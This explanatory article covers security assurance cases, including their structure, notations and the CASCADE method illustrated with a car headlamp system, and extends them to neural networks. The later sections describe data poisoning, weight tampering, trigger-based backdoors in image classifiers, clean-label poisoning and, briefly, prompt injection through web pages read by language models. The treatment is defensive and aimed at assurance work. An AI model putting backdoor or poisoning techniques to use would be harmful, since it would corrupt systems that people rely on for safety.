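# Security assurance cases for neural-network components: data poisoning and weight tampering

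## What is a security assurance case, and how does it differ from a safety case?

A security assurance case, or security case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system or component is acceptably secure. Developers usually write it for a customer, certifier or regulator, who must decide whether to accept the system. It developed from the safety case, which is the same kind of argument that a system is acceptably safe. Both are types of assurance case, the general term for such an argument that a system has a stated property in a stated context.

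Security cases usually cover code, hardware, networks and stored data. Many products now also contain a neural network, whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. An attacker who corrupts that data, or alters the numbers that training produces, can change what the product does without changing its code. Security cases were not developed with neural networks in mind, and it is an open question whether engineers can extend them to cover these components.

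### The parts of a case

In *Evidence of Assurance*, Weinstock and Lipson (2013) compare a security case to a court case in which the system's stakeholders are the jury. They point out that evidence does not win a trial until someone organizes it into an argument.

The argument starts with a top claim, which must be a statement that is either true or false. Goodenough, Lipson and Weinstock (2007), in *Arguing Security*, a guide from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, give examples that fail this test: "Hazard Log for System Y" is the name of a document, and "Run static analysis tool Z" is an instruction. They prefer "System X is acceptably secure" to "System X is secure" because "acceptably" leaves room to weigh costs against risks. They also keep the means of achieving security out of the top claim. If the system relies on a private network, for example, that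 fact belongs lower in the argument, among the reasons.

The word "acceptably" needs a definition, which belongs in the context, a note attached to a claim that defines its terms or points to a document that does. A strategy is the stated rule by which the author splits a claim into smaller claims. The author keeps splitting until a test result, a review or some other record can support each claim directly. These records are the evidence. Adelard, a British firm that sells software for writing assurance cases, defines an assumption as a supporting proposition that has no support within the argument. It notes that authors can use assumptions to flag uncertainty or to mark a point that another party has to settle. A justification is the reason for choosing a particular strategy.

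Goodenough and colleagues work through an example about buffer overflows. A buffer overflow is a programming error in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, so that the surplus spills over whatever lies next to it. Attackers have long used the spill to take control of programs. In outline the case runs as follows:

- Top claim: the system is acceptably secure. Context: a document that fixes what "acceptably" means for this system.
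  - Strategy: argue over the stages of the software's life, with one claim each for requirements, design, coding and operation.
    - Claim: the code has no defects that lead to vulnerabilities. Strategy: argue from what the developers did to prevent such defects and what they did to detect them.
      - Claim: the code has no buffer overflows.
        - Evidence: the programmers' training records.
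        - Evidence: the results of a code review by experienced programmers.
        - Evidence: the output of a static analysis tool (a program that examines code without running it), with a reason why each of its warnings was a false alarm.
        - Evidence: the results of tests with invalid inputs.

Each indentation in this list is an inference that a reader can dispute. Goodenough and colleagues write the skeleton of a case as a chain of conditionals: if evidence B then claim 4, if evidence C then claim 5, if claims 4 and 5 then claim 3, and so on up to claim 1. The top claim can be false even when the evidence is flawless, because one of the conditionals does not hold. An author who splits a claim into subclaims may leave something out, and a completeness claim states that the split has omitted nothing relevant. The evidence at the bottom may also be weak, and a confidence claim states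 that it is strong enough for the claim it supports.

The four items of evidence in the example differ a good deal in strength. A training record concerns the programmer and gives very little information about the program. The British Ministry of Defence's guidance on safety arguments, *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, classes staff competence and the process staff followed as qualitative or indirect evidence. A clean report from the analysis tool is direct evidence about the code, but only for the kinds of overflow the tool can recognise. Goodenough and colleagues accept that further information could overturn the claim, and they recommend that an author supply more evidence when the consequences of being wrong are worse.

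The top-level split is also a choice. *A Sample Security Assurance Case Pattern* (Hong Fong and Wheeler, 2018) starts from the claim that a system "is adequately secure against moderate threats" and divides it into two supporting claims. The first is that the developers have identified the security requirements and built functions to meet them: confidentiality (only the right people can read the data), integrity (only the right people can change it) and availability (it is there when needed). The second is that security was part of every process in the software's life. The pattern also has a place for software that the developers reuse from elsewhere, which can cause security problems but doesn't obviously belong to any of the four stages in the earlier example. An author who started from those stages could still cover reused software, but nothing in the structure would prompt them to do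 so.

### Two notations

Authors can write a case as prose, but reviewers often find a diagram easier to follow. Two notations are in common use. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) originated at the University of York in the 1990s for presenting safety cases. A working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) maintains its reference text, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Hong Fong and Wheeler chose the other notation, Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE), because it has fewer symbols.

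| Part of the case | GSN | CAE |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "Goal", a rectangle | "Claim", an oval |
| Link from a claim to its support | "Strategy", a parallelogram | "Argument", a rounded rectangle |
| Evidence | "Solution", a circle | "Evidence", a rectangle |
| Context | A box with rounded sides | No symbol in the basic set |
| Assumption, justification | A symbol for each | No symbol in the basic set |

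GSN lets the author omit the strategy where the layout makes it obvious. A small diamond under a claim marks it as still needing development, so readers can see that the case is unfinished.

The argument matters more than the diagram that depicts it. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, contrasts assurance cases with older guidelines and standards, which essentially specify only the evidence that a developer must produce; the main novelty of a case is that the argument is explicit. MITRE (2025), an American non-profit research organisation, similarly distinguishes prescriptive assurance, where compliance with a fixed process or set of tests is enough ("one size fits all"), from goal-oriented assurance, where the developer states an outcome and must argue that the system achieves it. A developer can complete every item on a checklist without anyone having asked whether those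 items together make the system secure.

An explicit argument can still be a bad one. The international standard for assurance cases (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022) specifies their structure and vocabulary but sets no requirements for the quality of their contents. The best-known warning about this comes from Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft. He wrote that a diagram whose top box already states that the aircraft is acceptably safe can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, and he criticised consultants for producing charts yards long that had become an end in themselves. He was writing about safety cases, but a security case can create the same false confidence.

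### Why the form moved to security

Safety engineers in Europe had used assurance cases for more than a decade when Weinstock and Lipson described a growing interest in applying them elsewhere, especially to security. Assurance cases appealed partly because security is hard to demonstrate for the same reasons as safety. Hong Fong and Wheeler describe both as emergent properties, which arise from all the components and their surroundings together. Both are also negative properties, meaning that the system must never do something. Tests can show that the system didn't do it under the conditions tested, but no number of tests can show that it never will. Engineers therefore need a way to combine many partial reasons for believing that a system is secure, and safety engineers were already using assurance cases to do this for safety.

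A second pressure came from safety work. Once a control system is connected to a network, an intruder may be able to issue its commands, so a safety case that ignores intruders is incomplete. Paulitsch and Bloomfield describe "security-informed" safety cases, which justify the safety of a system while taking the effect of security into account, and apply the method to a gateway that controls traffic between networks. Safety and security can also conflict. Locking a drug pump after several wrong passwords makes it more secure, but may make it less safe when a nurse needs to use it.

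*Security Assurance Cases: Motivation and the State of the Art*, a report by Rob Alexander, Richard Hawkins and Tim Kelly of the University of York, examines how safety cases can be adapted for security. CESG, then the British government's technical authority for information assurance, commissioned the report and presented it to other specialists in a set of conference slides, *Security Assurance Cases* (2011). The York researchers found that the parts of a safety case carry over unchanged, but the content needs rethinking because a security argument must account for an intelligent attacker.

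### What changes when somebody attacks

Unlike a worn bearing, an attacker looks for a system's weakest point, and the York researchers stress that attackers probe a system and adapt to what they find. If a developer closes the route that most attackers use, some will give up but others will switch to another route, so the risk falls by less than the closed route's share of past attacks. Attackers also break rules that the designer assumed they would follow. Weinstock and Lipson illustrate this with the scene in *Raiders of the Lost Ark* in which Indiana Jones, facing a master swordsman, pulls out a gun, against which the swordsman's skill is no defence. They write that vulnerabilities arise when assumptions about the environment are wrong or when a supposed limit on an adversary's behaviour does not exist.

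This undermines the use of probabilities. Suppose a car has two obstacle detectors, and each misses one obstacle in a thousand. If the misses are independent, both detectors fail together on one obstacle in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000), and a safety case can build on that figure. But if an attacker finds an object that both detectors miss and puts it in the road, both fail every time. The one-in-a-million figure applies only to obstacles that turn up by chance. For reasons like this, Alexander, Hawkins and Kelly doubt that anyone can attach credible probabilities to what attackers will do. Safety engineers also struggle to put figures on faults in software design, but they can at least measure how often hardware breaks.

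A security case can describe the attacker instead of giving a frequency, and readers need this context to understand its claims. For example, Hong Fong and Wheeler qualify their top claim with the words "against moderate threats". They add that a system that must withstand a nation state, or an insider on the development team, requires much more.

Operating experience is also weaker evidence for security than for safety. A long record of trouble-free service helps support a safety case, though it is seldom sufficient. Weinstock and Lipson observe that a record without security incidents may mean only that nobody attacked during the period, or that the system could not detect the attacks that took place.

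Lastly, threats change after release. A security measure can lose its value within hours when a new attack technique becomes public, even though the product hasn't changed, whereas a brake does not wear faster because of published research. Goodenough and colleagues advise developers to maintain the case after deployment, especially whenever they modify the system. The York researchers' point implies that developers should also review the case whenever attackers learn something new.

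### What writing a case can reveal

Building an assurance case is laborious, and developers may reasonably ask why they need one when the system already has requirements, a design and test reports. Goodenough and colleagues argue that even an outline, drawn up early, helps developers focus on what needs to be assured and what evidence they still have to produce.

Suppose that the developers have identified a threat and written no requirement to match it. In a set of separate documents such a gap is easy to overlook, because the list of threats and the list of requirements can each look complete. In a case the threat produces a claim, "the system counters this threat", and the author finds nothing to put beneath it. Writing the case can also cast doubt on a mitigation: the developers have named a measure against a threat, but the case has to include a reason why the measure would work, and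 the reason may turn out to be thin. And it can bring out unmet dependencies, places where one security function relies on something that the system does not supply. (An audit log that relies on a trustworthy clock, in a system without one, would be an example.)

All of these gaps lie in the links between documents, where an explicit argument directs the reader's attention. A careful second reading of the documents might also find them.

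The practical value of security assurance cases is less certain. Mohamad, Steghöfer and Scandariato reviewed 51 papers on the subject in *Security Assurance Cases* (2020) and judged the practical support for writing such cases to be immature. Goodenough and colleagues believed that security cases would be worth their cost but conceded that hard evidence was still lacking. Secrecy is one obstacle. Hong Fong and Wheeler report that many organisations treat their cases as highly confidential, so public examples are rare. The examples that are public tend to concern conventional software. For instance, *A Case Study of Security Case Development* (Nguyen-Tuong, Rodes and colleagues, 2015) presents a case built around a technique that rewrites finished programs to stop command injection, an attack in which an outsider inserts their own commands into those a program issues.

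### Neural networks, and the ways to corrupt them

In the buffer overflow example, the reviewers could read the code and look for the error. A neural network gives them much less to read. It is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine what it computes. Its input might be the pixels of a camera image and its output a score for each kind of road sign. The code that does the arithmetic is short and similar across networks, so a network that recognises road signs differs from one that recognises tumours mainly in its weights.

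A training program sets the network's weights. The developers first collect training data, such as a hundred thousand photographs of road signs, and label each photograph with the correct answer. The program runs the network on these examples, measures how far its outputs are from the labels, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this until the error is small. Networks that produce text need no human labels for most of their training, because the next word in each passage serves as the correct answer.

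Training a large network from scratch is expensive, so many developers start with a pre-trained model, which another organisation has already trained on a large, general dataset. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset of their own to adjust the weights to the new task. These developers inherit weights that came from data they may never have seen. After training, developers normally freeze the weights and run the network on new inputs, which is called inference. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training.

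Training turns a dataset *D* into weights *w*, and at inference the network computes an output *f*(*x*, *w*) from an input *x*. An attacker can interfere with *D*, *w*, *x* or *f*.

Data poisoning is interference with *D*, in which the attacker adds, removes or alters training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Suppose an email provider trains its spam filter on messages that users have marked as "junk" or "wanted". A spammer opens a few hundred accounts and marks his own advertisements as wanted, and after the next round of training the filter lets them through. He does this without breaking into the provider's systems, and the training program works as designed on the mislabelled messages.

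In weight tampering, the attacker changes the weights *w* outside the approved training process, whether in storage, in transit or in the memory of the running machine. For example, an intruder on the server that sends updates to a fleet of cars might replace the weights file for the road-sign network with an altered one. The training data may still be clean. The difference from data poisoning matters for evidence, because comparing the file in the car with the one the developers approved would expose this intruder but not the spammer, whose poisoned filter is the file the provider approved.

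A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. For example, a road-sign network with a backdoor might classify every ordinary stop sign correctly but report a speed limit whenever a small yellow square is stuck to the sign. An attacker can plant a backdoor through either poisoned data or altered weights. Not all poisoning produces a backdoor. The spam filter in the earlier example has no trigger and gives the wrong answer about one sender's messages. Backdoors are hard to find by testing because a test set without the trigger will not reveal them.

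An attacker can also leave the training data and weights intact and craft an input, *x*, that the network gets wrong. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples, and a pattern of stickers on a stop sign can be one. From the roadside, this may look identical to the backdoor, since in both cases a sign has something stuck on it and a car fails to stop. But the stickers exploit a weakness that training left in the network by accident, whereas the yellow square exploits one that an attacker put there beforehand, using access to the data or the weights. Proof that nobody tampered with either would rule out the yellow-square attack but not the sticker attack. The same distinction applies to networks that work with text. If somebody plants misleading instructions in a web page that a language model reads while answering a question, the weights don't change, so the attack is on the input.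 If a developer later collects that page and trains on it, the page becomes training data, and planting it may have been data poisoning.

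## How is the argument built from assets, threats and countermeasures?

The buffer overflow case split its claims by the stages of the software's life. An author can also start from the assets, which are things of value in or around the system that an attacker may target. The author lists the assets, works out how an attacker could harm each one, and argues that countermeasures block every such attack or limit its effect. In *CASCADE*, Mohamad, Jolak and colleagues (2023) developed a method of this kind for the car industry and call it asset-driven.

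CASCADE takes much of its structure from ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles. The standard requires a security case, which it calls a "cybersecurity case". It also sets out a threat analysis and risk assessment, in which engineers identify assets, the ways to attack them and the harm that would follow. Manufacturers who follow the standard have to do this analysis anyway, and a case with the same structure can reuse the results.

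### The blocks of CASCADE

The method divides a case into blocks, each of which draws on a different part of the work that the standard prescribes.

| Block | What it contains | Work under ISO/SAE 21434 that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The claim that the product is acceptably secure, with its context and assumptions | Definition of the product and its boundary |
| White-hat | Assets, and the security goals for each of them | Identification of assets and damage scenarios |
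| Black-hat | Claims that rule out threat scenarios and attack paths | Identification of threat scenarios, analysis of attack paths |
| Resolver | The treatment of each risk, and the resulting requirements | Risk ratings, treatment decisions, security requirements |
| Evidence | Test reports, reviews and other records | Verification and validation reports |

In addition to these blocks, the case has a reusable sub-case about the company, and every block includes claims about the quality of the case itself. Mohamad (2023), in *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains*, explains that the division lets different people work on different blocks as development proceeds. This is useful because the people who know which parts of a car matter often don't know how to break into them.

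### From the top claim to a security goal

Mohamad and colleagues illustrate CASCADE with a car's headlamp system, the same example ISO/SAE 21434 uses for its analysis. The branch described here, in simplified wording, follows one message through all the levels. When the driver turns the headlamp switch, a small computer called a control unit sends this message, the lamp request, to a second unit that switches the power to the lamp. The message travels over a Controller Area Network (CAN), shared wiring that connects many of a car's computers.

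The top claim is that the headlamp system is acceptably secure. Its context has to state where the system ends, for example whether it includes the navigation unit connected to the same network. The context also includes assumptions, which can greatly reduce the work. If the author assumes that attackers have no physical access to the car, the case doesn't have to address attacks through the diagnostic socket under the dashboard. A reviewer might well reject that assumption, because cars spend most of their time parked in public.

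In the white-hat block, the engineers list the assets and the components that use or have access to them. They follow each asset at rest, on the move and in use, because protection in one state may be ineffective in another. Encrypting a stored file does not protect its contents once a program has decrypted them. The lamp request is on the move while it crosses the network and in use when the power unit reads it. The power unit's program is at rest in memory until the car starts. Mohamad recounts that Luburić and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar approach, in which they trace data through a system and argue that every component that stores, processes or transmits a sensitive asset is secure. Their example, a conference management system, stays at a high level, whereas CASCADE continues down to specific requirements.

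The engineers then decide which security properties (confidentiality, integrity or availability) each asset needs. Confidentiality matters little for the lamp request, since anybody on the road can see whether the headlamps are on. The request needs availability because the lamp has to respond when the driver turns the switch, and integrity because a false request could turn the lamp off. Each pairing of an asset with a property it needs becomes a security goal. The goal for this branch is to preserve the integrity of the lamp request.

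A damage scenario describes the harm that follows if the goal fails. If a false request turns the headlamps off on an unlit road at night, the driver may hit a tree. If a false request turns them on in a parked car, the battery may go flat. Under the standard, engineers rate each scenario's impact on safety, money, vehicle operation and privacy from negligible to severe. The same loss of integrity can therefore produce scenarios that deserve very different amounts of protection.

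### From the goal to an attack path

The black-hat block covers the ways in which an attacker could defeat the security goals. Engineers often search for threat scenarios with STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft whose name comes from the initials of six kinds of threat:

- **Spoofing** is pretending to be somebody or something else. A device on the network sends lamp requests as though it were the control unit.
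- **Tampering** is altering data or code. An intruder changes the program in the power unit.
- **Repudiation** is denying an action when no record can prove it. A mechanic installs altered software and later denies having done so.
- **Information disclosure** is revealing data to somebody who should not have it. An intruder copies a secret key out of the control unit.
- **Denial of service** is making something unavailable. A device floods the network so that real lamp requests do not arrive.
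- **Elevation of privilege** is gaining rights that one should not have. A music app that may only play sound gains the ability to send messages to the rest of the car.

The headings help engineers think of threats they might otherwise forget. They do not prove that the resulting list is complete, and one attack can fall under several headings.

Spoofing is a serious threat to the lamp request because a CAN message identifies its subject but contains no proof of who sent it. The message also has a checksum, a number calculated from its contents, which lets the receiver detect whether electrical noise has changed some of the bits. But an attacker's device can calculate a correct checksum for a false message as easily as the control unit can for a real one, so the checksum is almost no evidence against a deliberate attack.

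An attack path is a sequence of steps that carries out a threat scenario. In this branch, an intruder breaks into the navigation unit through its mobile connection and uses the unit to send a false request to turn off the headlamps. The power unit accepts the request, and the headlamps go out. The same threat scenario can also be carried out through other paths, such as an attack from a device plugged into the diagnostic socket.

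CASCADE turns each path into a claim by negating it. The claim here is that an intruder who controls the navigation unit cannot make the power unit act on a false lamp request. If a threat *T* has the known attack paths *P*₁ to *P*ₙ, the argument that *T* cannot happen has this form, where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and":

¬*P*₁ ∧ ¬*P*₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬*P*ₙ ∧ (there is no other path) → ¬*T*

The author has to rule out every attack path, because an attacker needs only one that works. Engineers can test the power unit against each path they know about, but those tests can't support the claim that no other path exists.

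### Treatment, requirement and evidence

In the resolver block, the engineers assess the risk of each attack path and decide what to do about it. Under ISO/SAE 21434, they combine the impact of the damage scenario with the feasibility of the attack to get a risk value from 1 to 5. The feasibility rating can take account of the time, expertise, equipment and inside knowledge an attacker would need. Because it describes how hard an attack would be, engineers can rate feasibility without knowing how often anyone will attempt one. This partly avoids the York researchers' objection to putting probabilities on attackers, although the ratings still rest on expert judgement and can go out of date when someone publishes an easier method.

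CASCADE allows engineers to accept a risk, mitigate it or transfer it to another party. Only mitigation readily supports a negated attack path, which is a claim that the attack is impossible. If the company accepts the risk or insures against it, the attack may still be possible, which would make that claim false. The case author then has to weaken the claim, for instance to "the remaining risk from this path is acceptable".

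For the false lamp request, the engineers choose mitigation and require the power unit to act on a lamp request only if it carries a valid message authentication code. The control unit calculates this code from the message and a secret key shared with the power unit. The navigation unit does not have the key, so an intruder who controls that unit cannot produce a valid code for a false request. The calculation also includes a counter that increases with every message, because otherwise an intruder could record a genuine request and resend it later.

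The evidence for the requirement could include a report of a test in which engineers sent the power unit messages with missing, wrong and repeated codes, and the unit rejected them all. A design review could confirm that the navigation unit has no access to the key, and an inspection of the production line could confirm that the factory gives each car its own key. These records support one negated path. They don't show that the lamp request stays available, because an intruder can flood the network without a valid code. They also don't cover an intruder who takes over the control unit, which has the key. The argument needs a separate branch for each of these two threats.

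An author does not have to take every branch this far. Mohamad notes that authors can attach evidence at any level, so if the engineers can show that an asset is not exposed to any threat scenario, they can attach that evidence to the claim about the asset and end the branch there. When an author cannot find evidence for a claim, either the claim is still too general or the developers need to do more work, such as writing more tests.

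The level of detail also depends on the reader. In a workshop with Mohamad and his colleagues, staff at a vehicle maker suggested using security cases to show compliance to authorities, decide whether a product was ready to ship, check on suppliers and defend the company in court. A development team may want requirements that reach down to individual pieces of code, while an outside party may need much less detail. Suppliers may also want to keep parts of their case secret. Mohamad suggests that a secret part could appear in the manufacturer's case as a closed box with some information about its contents attached, though the manufacturer would then be relying on an argument it could not fully read.

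### The company sub-case and the quality claims

Some claims apply to everything a company makes, such as that it has a cybersecurity policy and enforces it. CASCADE puts these in a generic sub-case, so that product teams don't have to argue them again in both the headlamp case and the brake case. *Evaluating the Role of Security Assurance Cases in Agile Medical Device Development* (Fransson, Andersson and colleagues, 2024) gives mandatory security training and firewalls as further examples. Each product team still has to check that the shared claims are true of its own product, because a policy that head office enforces may not have reached, for example, the contractor who wrote the headlamp software.

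CASCADE also includes claims about the case itself. Each strategy has a completeness claim, so the headlamp case needs one each for the list of assets, the security goals, the threat scenarios and the attack paths. If an engineer forgets the diagnostic socket, the completeness claim for the attack paths is false, even if all the other claims in the branch are true. Suitable evidence might be a record that independent specialists searched for further paths and found none, which makes a gap less likely but does not rule one out.

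Collecting the requirements can also leave gaps, because companies often do not mark which lines of a long specification concern security. Mohamad and his colleagues trained a program to pick out those lines, using 3,880 requirements from fifteen documents. On documents it had not been trained on, an average of more than 84% of the requirements it selected concerned security, but it found only 77% of the security requirements. In one of three vehicle regulations, it found half. Such a tool can speed up the search, but it misses too many requirements to support a completeness claim by itself.

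CASCADE adds a confidence claim wherever evidence supports a claim. The case author defines in the strategy how strong the evidence has to be, and must support the confidence claim with evidence too. For the authentication test, that might be a record of how many kinds of invalid message the engineers tried and whether they tested the production version of the software. A reviewer could then question how reliable that record is, and do the same for any further evidence, so at some point people have to rely on judgement. How to measure confidence is a separate and disputed subject.

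### Other ways to split a security case

CASCADE is one of many methods. In their review of 51 papers, Mohamad and colleagues found 26 approaches to building a security case or part of one. They started with 8,440 search results from three scientific databases in January 2019, kept the 44 papers that met their criteria, and added seven more by following references. The approaches split their claims in several ways, and some used more than one:

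| Basis for splitting claims | Papers |
|---|---|
| Analysis of threats, vulnerabilities, assets or risks | 8 |
| Requirements | 5 |
| Security properties, such as confidentiality | 5 |
| System and security goals | 4 |
| Software components or features | 3 |
| Security standards and principles | 2 |
| A ready-made model of argument | 1 |
| Stages of development | 1 |

CASCADE belongs to the largest group, but it uses several of these strategies at different levels, with assets near the top, followed by security properties, threats and finally requirements. The counts show what researchers have proposed, not which split works best. Mohamad points out that few studies compare approaches in different settings, so companies have to find out by trial which one suits them.

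Researchers have paid much less attention to evidence. Of the 26 approaches, 16 claim to cover whole cases, six cover only the argument and four cover only the evidence. Five of the 16 give no example of the evidence. Test results are the most common kind of evidence, appearing in 12 papers. Of the approaches that concentrate on evidence, one rates the results of security tests by severity, one searches a company's documents for useful records and one uses fuzz testing, in which a tool feeds a program many malformed inputs to see whether it fails.

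This imbalance is a practical problem because an author can always split a claim into smaller ones, but can only find out whether they are supportable by trying to attach evidence. For example, an author might stop splitting at "the power unit rejects false messages", but an engineer designing the test would soon have to ask which false messages, from which device, and with what knowledge of the key.

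### How far practitioners have tested the method

Mohamad and colleagues developed CASCADE in three rounds. They first applied an early version to a published case for a supermarket management system and showed it to security experts at vehicle makers. In response to the experts' comments, they fitted the method to companies' internal processes and added the quality claims. They then built the headlamp case and discussed it with security staff at a vehicle maker. Mohamad describes several sessions with a cybersecurity expert at Volvo Trucks, who compared the case with the company's own practices. The method matched those practices well, but the evaluation was not fully independent, because a co-author of the CASCADE article worked for Volvo Group, which owns Volvo Trucks.

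In the third round, two researchers separately assigned each requirement and work product in ISO/SAE 21434 to a place in a CASCADE case. Their initial agreement was 71%, and they resolved their differences afterwards. They concluded that a CASCADE case has room for everything the standard requires. The exercise tested the method's structure, and a case with a place for every required document can still contain poor ones. The initial disagreement suggests that two companies using the method might put the same requirement in different places.

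Fransson and colleagues applied the method in another industry, working with a pharmaceutical company of more than 50,000 employees on an app that collects sensitive patient data in clinical trials. The company treats the app as a medical device. Two of the researchers built part of a security case with the company's engineers, and six employees took part in interviews and group discussions. The study lists 17 uses for a security case, including preparing for regulators and deciding what to test. One employee, who coordinated the company's compliance work for medical software, wrote 15 of them.

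Fransson and colleagues also compared CASCADE with medical regulations and standards, including ISO 14971, which covers managing risks from medical devices. They found considerable overlap. For example, ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to identify hazards as completely as possible, and manufacturers can use completeness claims to argue that they have done so. Hazards unrelated to security, such as battery damage, fall outside a security case. The medical standards require security problems to be linked to patient harm, and CASCADE did not originally provide this link. The participants suggested marking the relevant claims with the coloured risk ratings that the company already used.

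To keep a case up to date when developers release new features every few weeks, the participants also proposed adding a security architect to the team that approves each feature. The architect would check that the case included any new assets before development began, and that the developers had updated the rest of the case before release. The study did not test this proposal, so it offers no evidence on how much work it would take or whether teams would keep doing it.

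The researchers acknowledge that they studied a single company, that the participants had learned about security cases mainly from them, and that the compliance coordinator alone had checked some of the results. A larger gap is that they did not compare products developed with and without a case, or measure whether writing one uncovered weaknesses that the developers would otherwise have missed. In both industries, they examined whether CASCADE suited the company and the regulations. The results suggest that the method is workable, but give little reason to expect it to make a product harder to attack.

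### What the method counts as an asset

Everything in a CASCADE case depends on the list of assets, because an asset missing from the list gets no security goals, threat scenarios or countermeasures. The method sorts assets into hardware, software, communication and data storage. In the headlamp system, the power unit is hardware, its program is software, the lamp request is communication, and the memory that stores the unit's settings is data storage.

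None of the four categories names training data or weights. An engineer could list a road-sign network's weights under data storage, since they reach the car as a file, and write an integrity goal for them. Training data is easier to miss. It usually stays with the developer or whoever collected it, so an engineer who goes through the car part by part will not come across it.

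## What does a neural network add to the list of assets and threats?

Most of what determines a road-sign network's weights is outside the car, at the developer and its suppliers and along public roads. The list of assets and threats therefore has to cover every stage from taking the first training photograph to running the network in the car.

Two published asset lists offer a starting point. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists 15 assets, based on the machine-learning platforms of Uber and Google. They include labelling and evaluation, which a list of files would miss. *Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems* (Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) lists 12 main assets and who might supply each one. Neither has separate entries for checkpoints (copies of the weights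 saved during training so that it can resume after a crash), for the compressed or compiled version that runs on the car's computer, or for the weights in that computer's memory. An attacker could change any of these without changing the original weight file, so each has its own row here.

| Asset | Who can write to it | Main property | Damage scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Anyone whose material the developers collect, including strangers | Integrity | The network learns from doctored pictures to ignore a real sign, and a car drives through a junction |
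| Labels | Labelling staff, contractors and their software | Integrity | A contractor marks "no entry" signs as "one way", and a car meets oncoming traffic |
| Validation and test sets | The evaluation team and its data suppliers | Integrity | An insider removes the pictures that the network gets wrong, and the company releases a network that fails in rain |
| Pre-trained weights | The organisation that trained them, and whoever runs the download site | Integrity | The network inherits a backdoor, and a car misses a stop sign that carries a trigger |
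| Training code and settings | The developers, and the authors of the libraries they use | Integrity | An altered library swaps labels during training, and cars misread speed limits |
| Checkpoints | The training program, and staff with accounts on the training computers | Integrity, availability | Training resumes from an altered copy, and the finished network confuses two signs |
| Released weight file | The release team, and anyone who controls the update server | Integrity | A whole fleet installs a substitute network overnight |
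| Compressed or compiled form | The conversion tool and the people who run it | Integrity | The converted network reads 30 as 80, although the original did not |
| Weights in memory | The car's own software, and anyone who can disturb its memory | Integrity, availability | The network stops recognising signs in the middle of a journey |

Confidentiality matters for some rows too. Street photographs show faces and number plates, and a competitor might want to copy the weight file.

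### Writing to a file without access to it

For an ordinary file, the second column is easy to fill in. Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, write a person's access to an asset as a function whose value can be "none", "read" or "write". In their example, a user called John has write access to training.csv, so he can alter or delete it. But if the file's contents come from photographs on public websites, a stranger who posts a photograph supplies an entry even though her access to the file is "none". Xiong, Buffett and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development*, use a finer scale on which an attacker can read, inject, modify or corrupt data. The stranger can inject data, and a check of the server's permissions would not reveal it.

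Some assets have no owner. Kawamoto and colleagues point out that perhaps nobody can control the roadsides where self-driving cars gather data. Nobody could then carry out a security goal for the roadside, so the developers have to check the photographs when they enter the collection. Of the twelve assets in Kawamoto and colleagues' list, six have two possible sources, counting "nobody" as a source, and two have three, which makes 2⁶ × 3² = 576 combinations. An assurance case that holds for a company that labels its own photographs may fail once the company hires a contractor to label them.

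The test set is an unusual asset because corrupting it does not change the network. Developers train the same weights but approve them based on a false result. In a security case, this undermines every claim that relies on the test report. Xiong and colleagues name test data as a poisoning target alongside training data. Corrupting the validation set, however, can change the weights, because developers use that set to choose the training settings.

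### Why weights are neither ordinary software nor ordinary data

An engineer using CASCADE's four categories could file the weights under software or data storage. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) sorts assets into five layers and similarly puts models and their parameters in the data layer, together with datasets, source code and passwords.

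A reviewer can't check weights the way she checks software, because individual weights have no specification. In the headlamp power unit's program, she can find the line that discards a message with an invalid code, point to the requirement behind it, and say what the unit will do wrong if somebody deletes it. But if one of the road-sign network's ten million weights is 0.0173, no document specifies that value, and if somebody changes it to 0.0181, she can't tell from the number that anything is wrong. Even two untampered training runs will usually end with different weights if they start from different random values. The reviewer can still compare the file with an approved copy or test the network as a whole.

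Data storage is also a poor fit because a weight file, like the poisoned spam filter, can be exactly the one the developers approved and still be harmful. Bitton and colleagues make a related point about training data. MulVAL, a program that works out how an attacker could move through a computer network, describes each computer by its software, running services, file permissions and connections, so it treats a training set like any other file. But an intruder who alters the training set can influence the trained model's decisions, and so do harm far beyond the computer that stores it.

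### A fourth state: being learned from

CASCADE has engineers trace each asset at rest, in transit and in use. For the training photographs, this leads to the familiar goals that nobody alters them on the server or on the way to the training computers, and that the training program reads the right files. Even when the photographs meet all these goals, the network can still learn something harmful from them.

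Suppose somebody sticks small yellow squares on the speed-limit signs in a town where a developer's camera car collects training pictures. The photographs are genuine, the labels are correct, and the company stores every image unaltered. The network may still learn that a yellow square means a speed limit, and whoever placed the squares could then disguise a stop sign by sticking one on it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the term clean-label poisoning for attacks in which the attacker has no control over the labels. Data can also do harm without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2025) lists low-quality or biased data as a risk but matches it to none of NIST's attacks, because nobody intends it.

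CASCADE therefore needs a fourth state, "being learned from". The goal for this state is that training on these photographs gives the network no behaviour that the developers would reject. Training needs a state separate from "in use" because the harm can last longer. If the power unit acts on a false lamp request, the next genuine request can correct the lamp, but the effect of a bad training photograph can remain in the network's weights after the developers delete the photograph, and it can pass to other networks that start from those weights.

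The countermeasures also differ. Under stated conditions, cryptographers can prove much about the message authentication codes that protect the lamp request. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used learning algorithms have no comparable proofs of security, and that developers adopt many defences because they appear to work in practice. A goal for the fourth state may therefore be hard to support.

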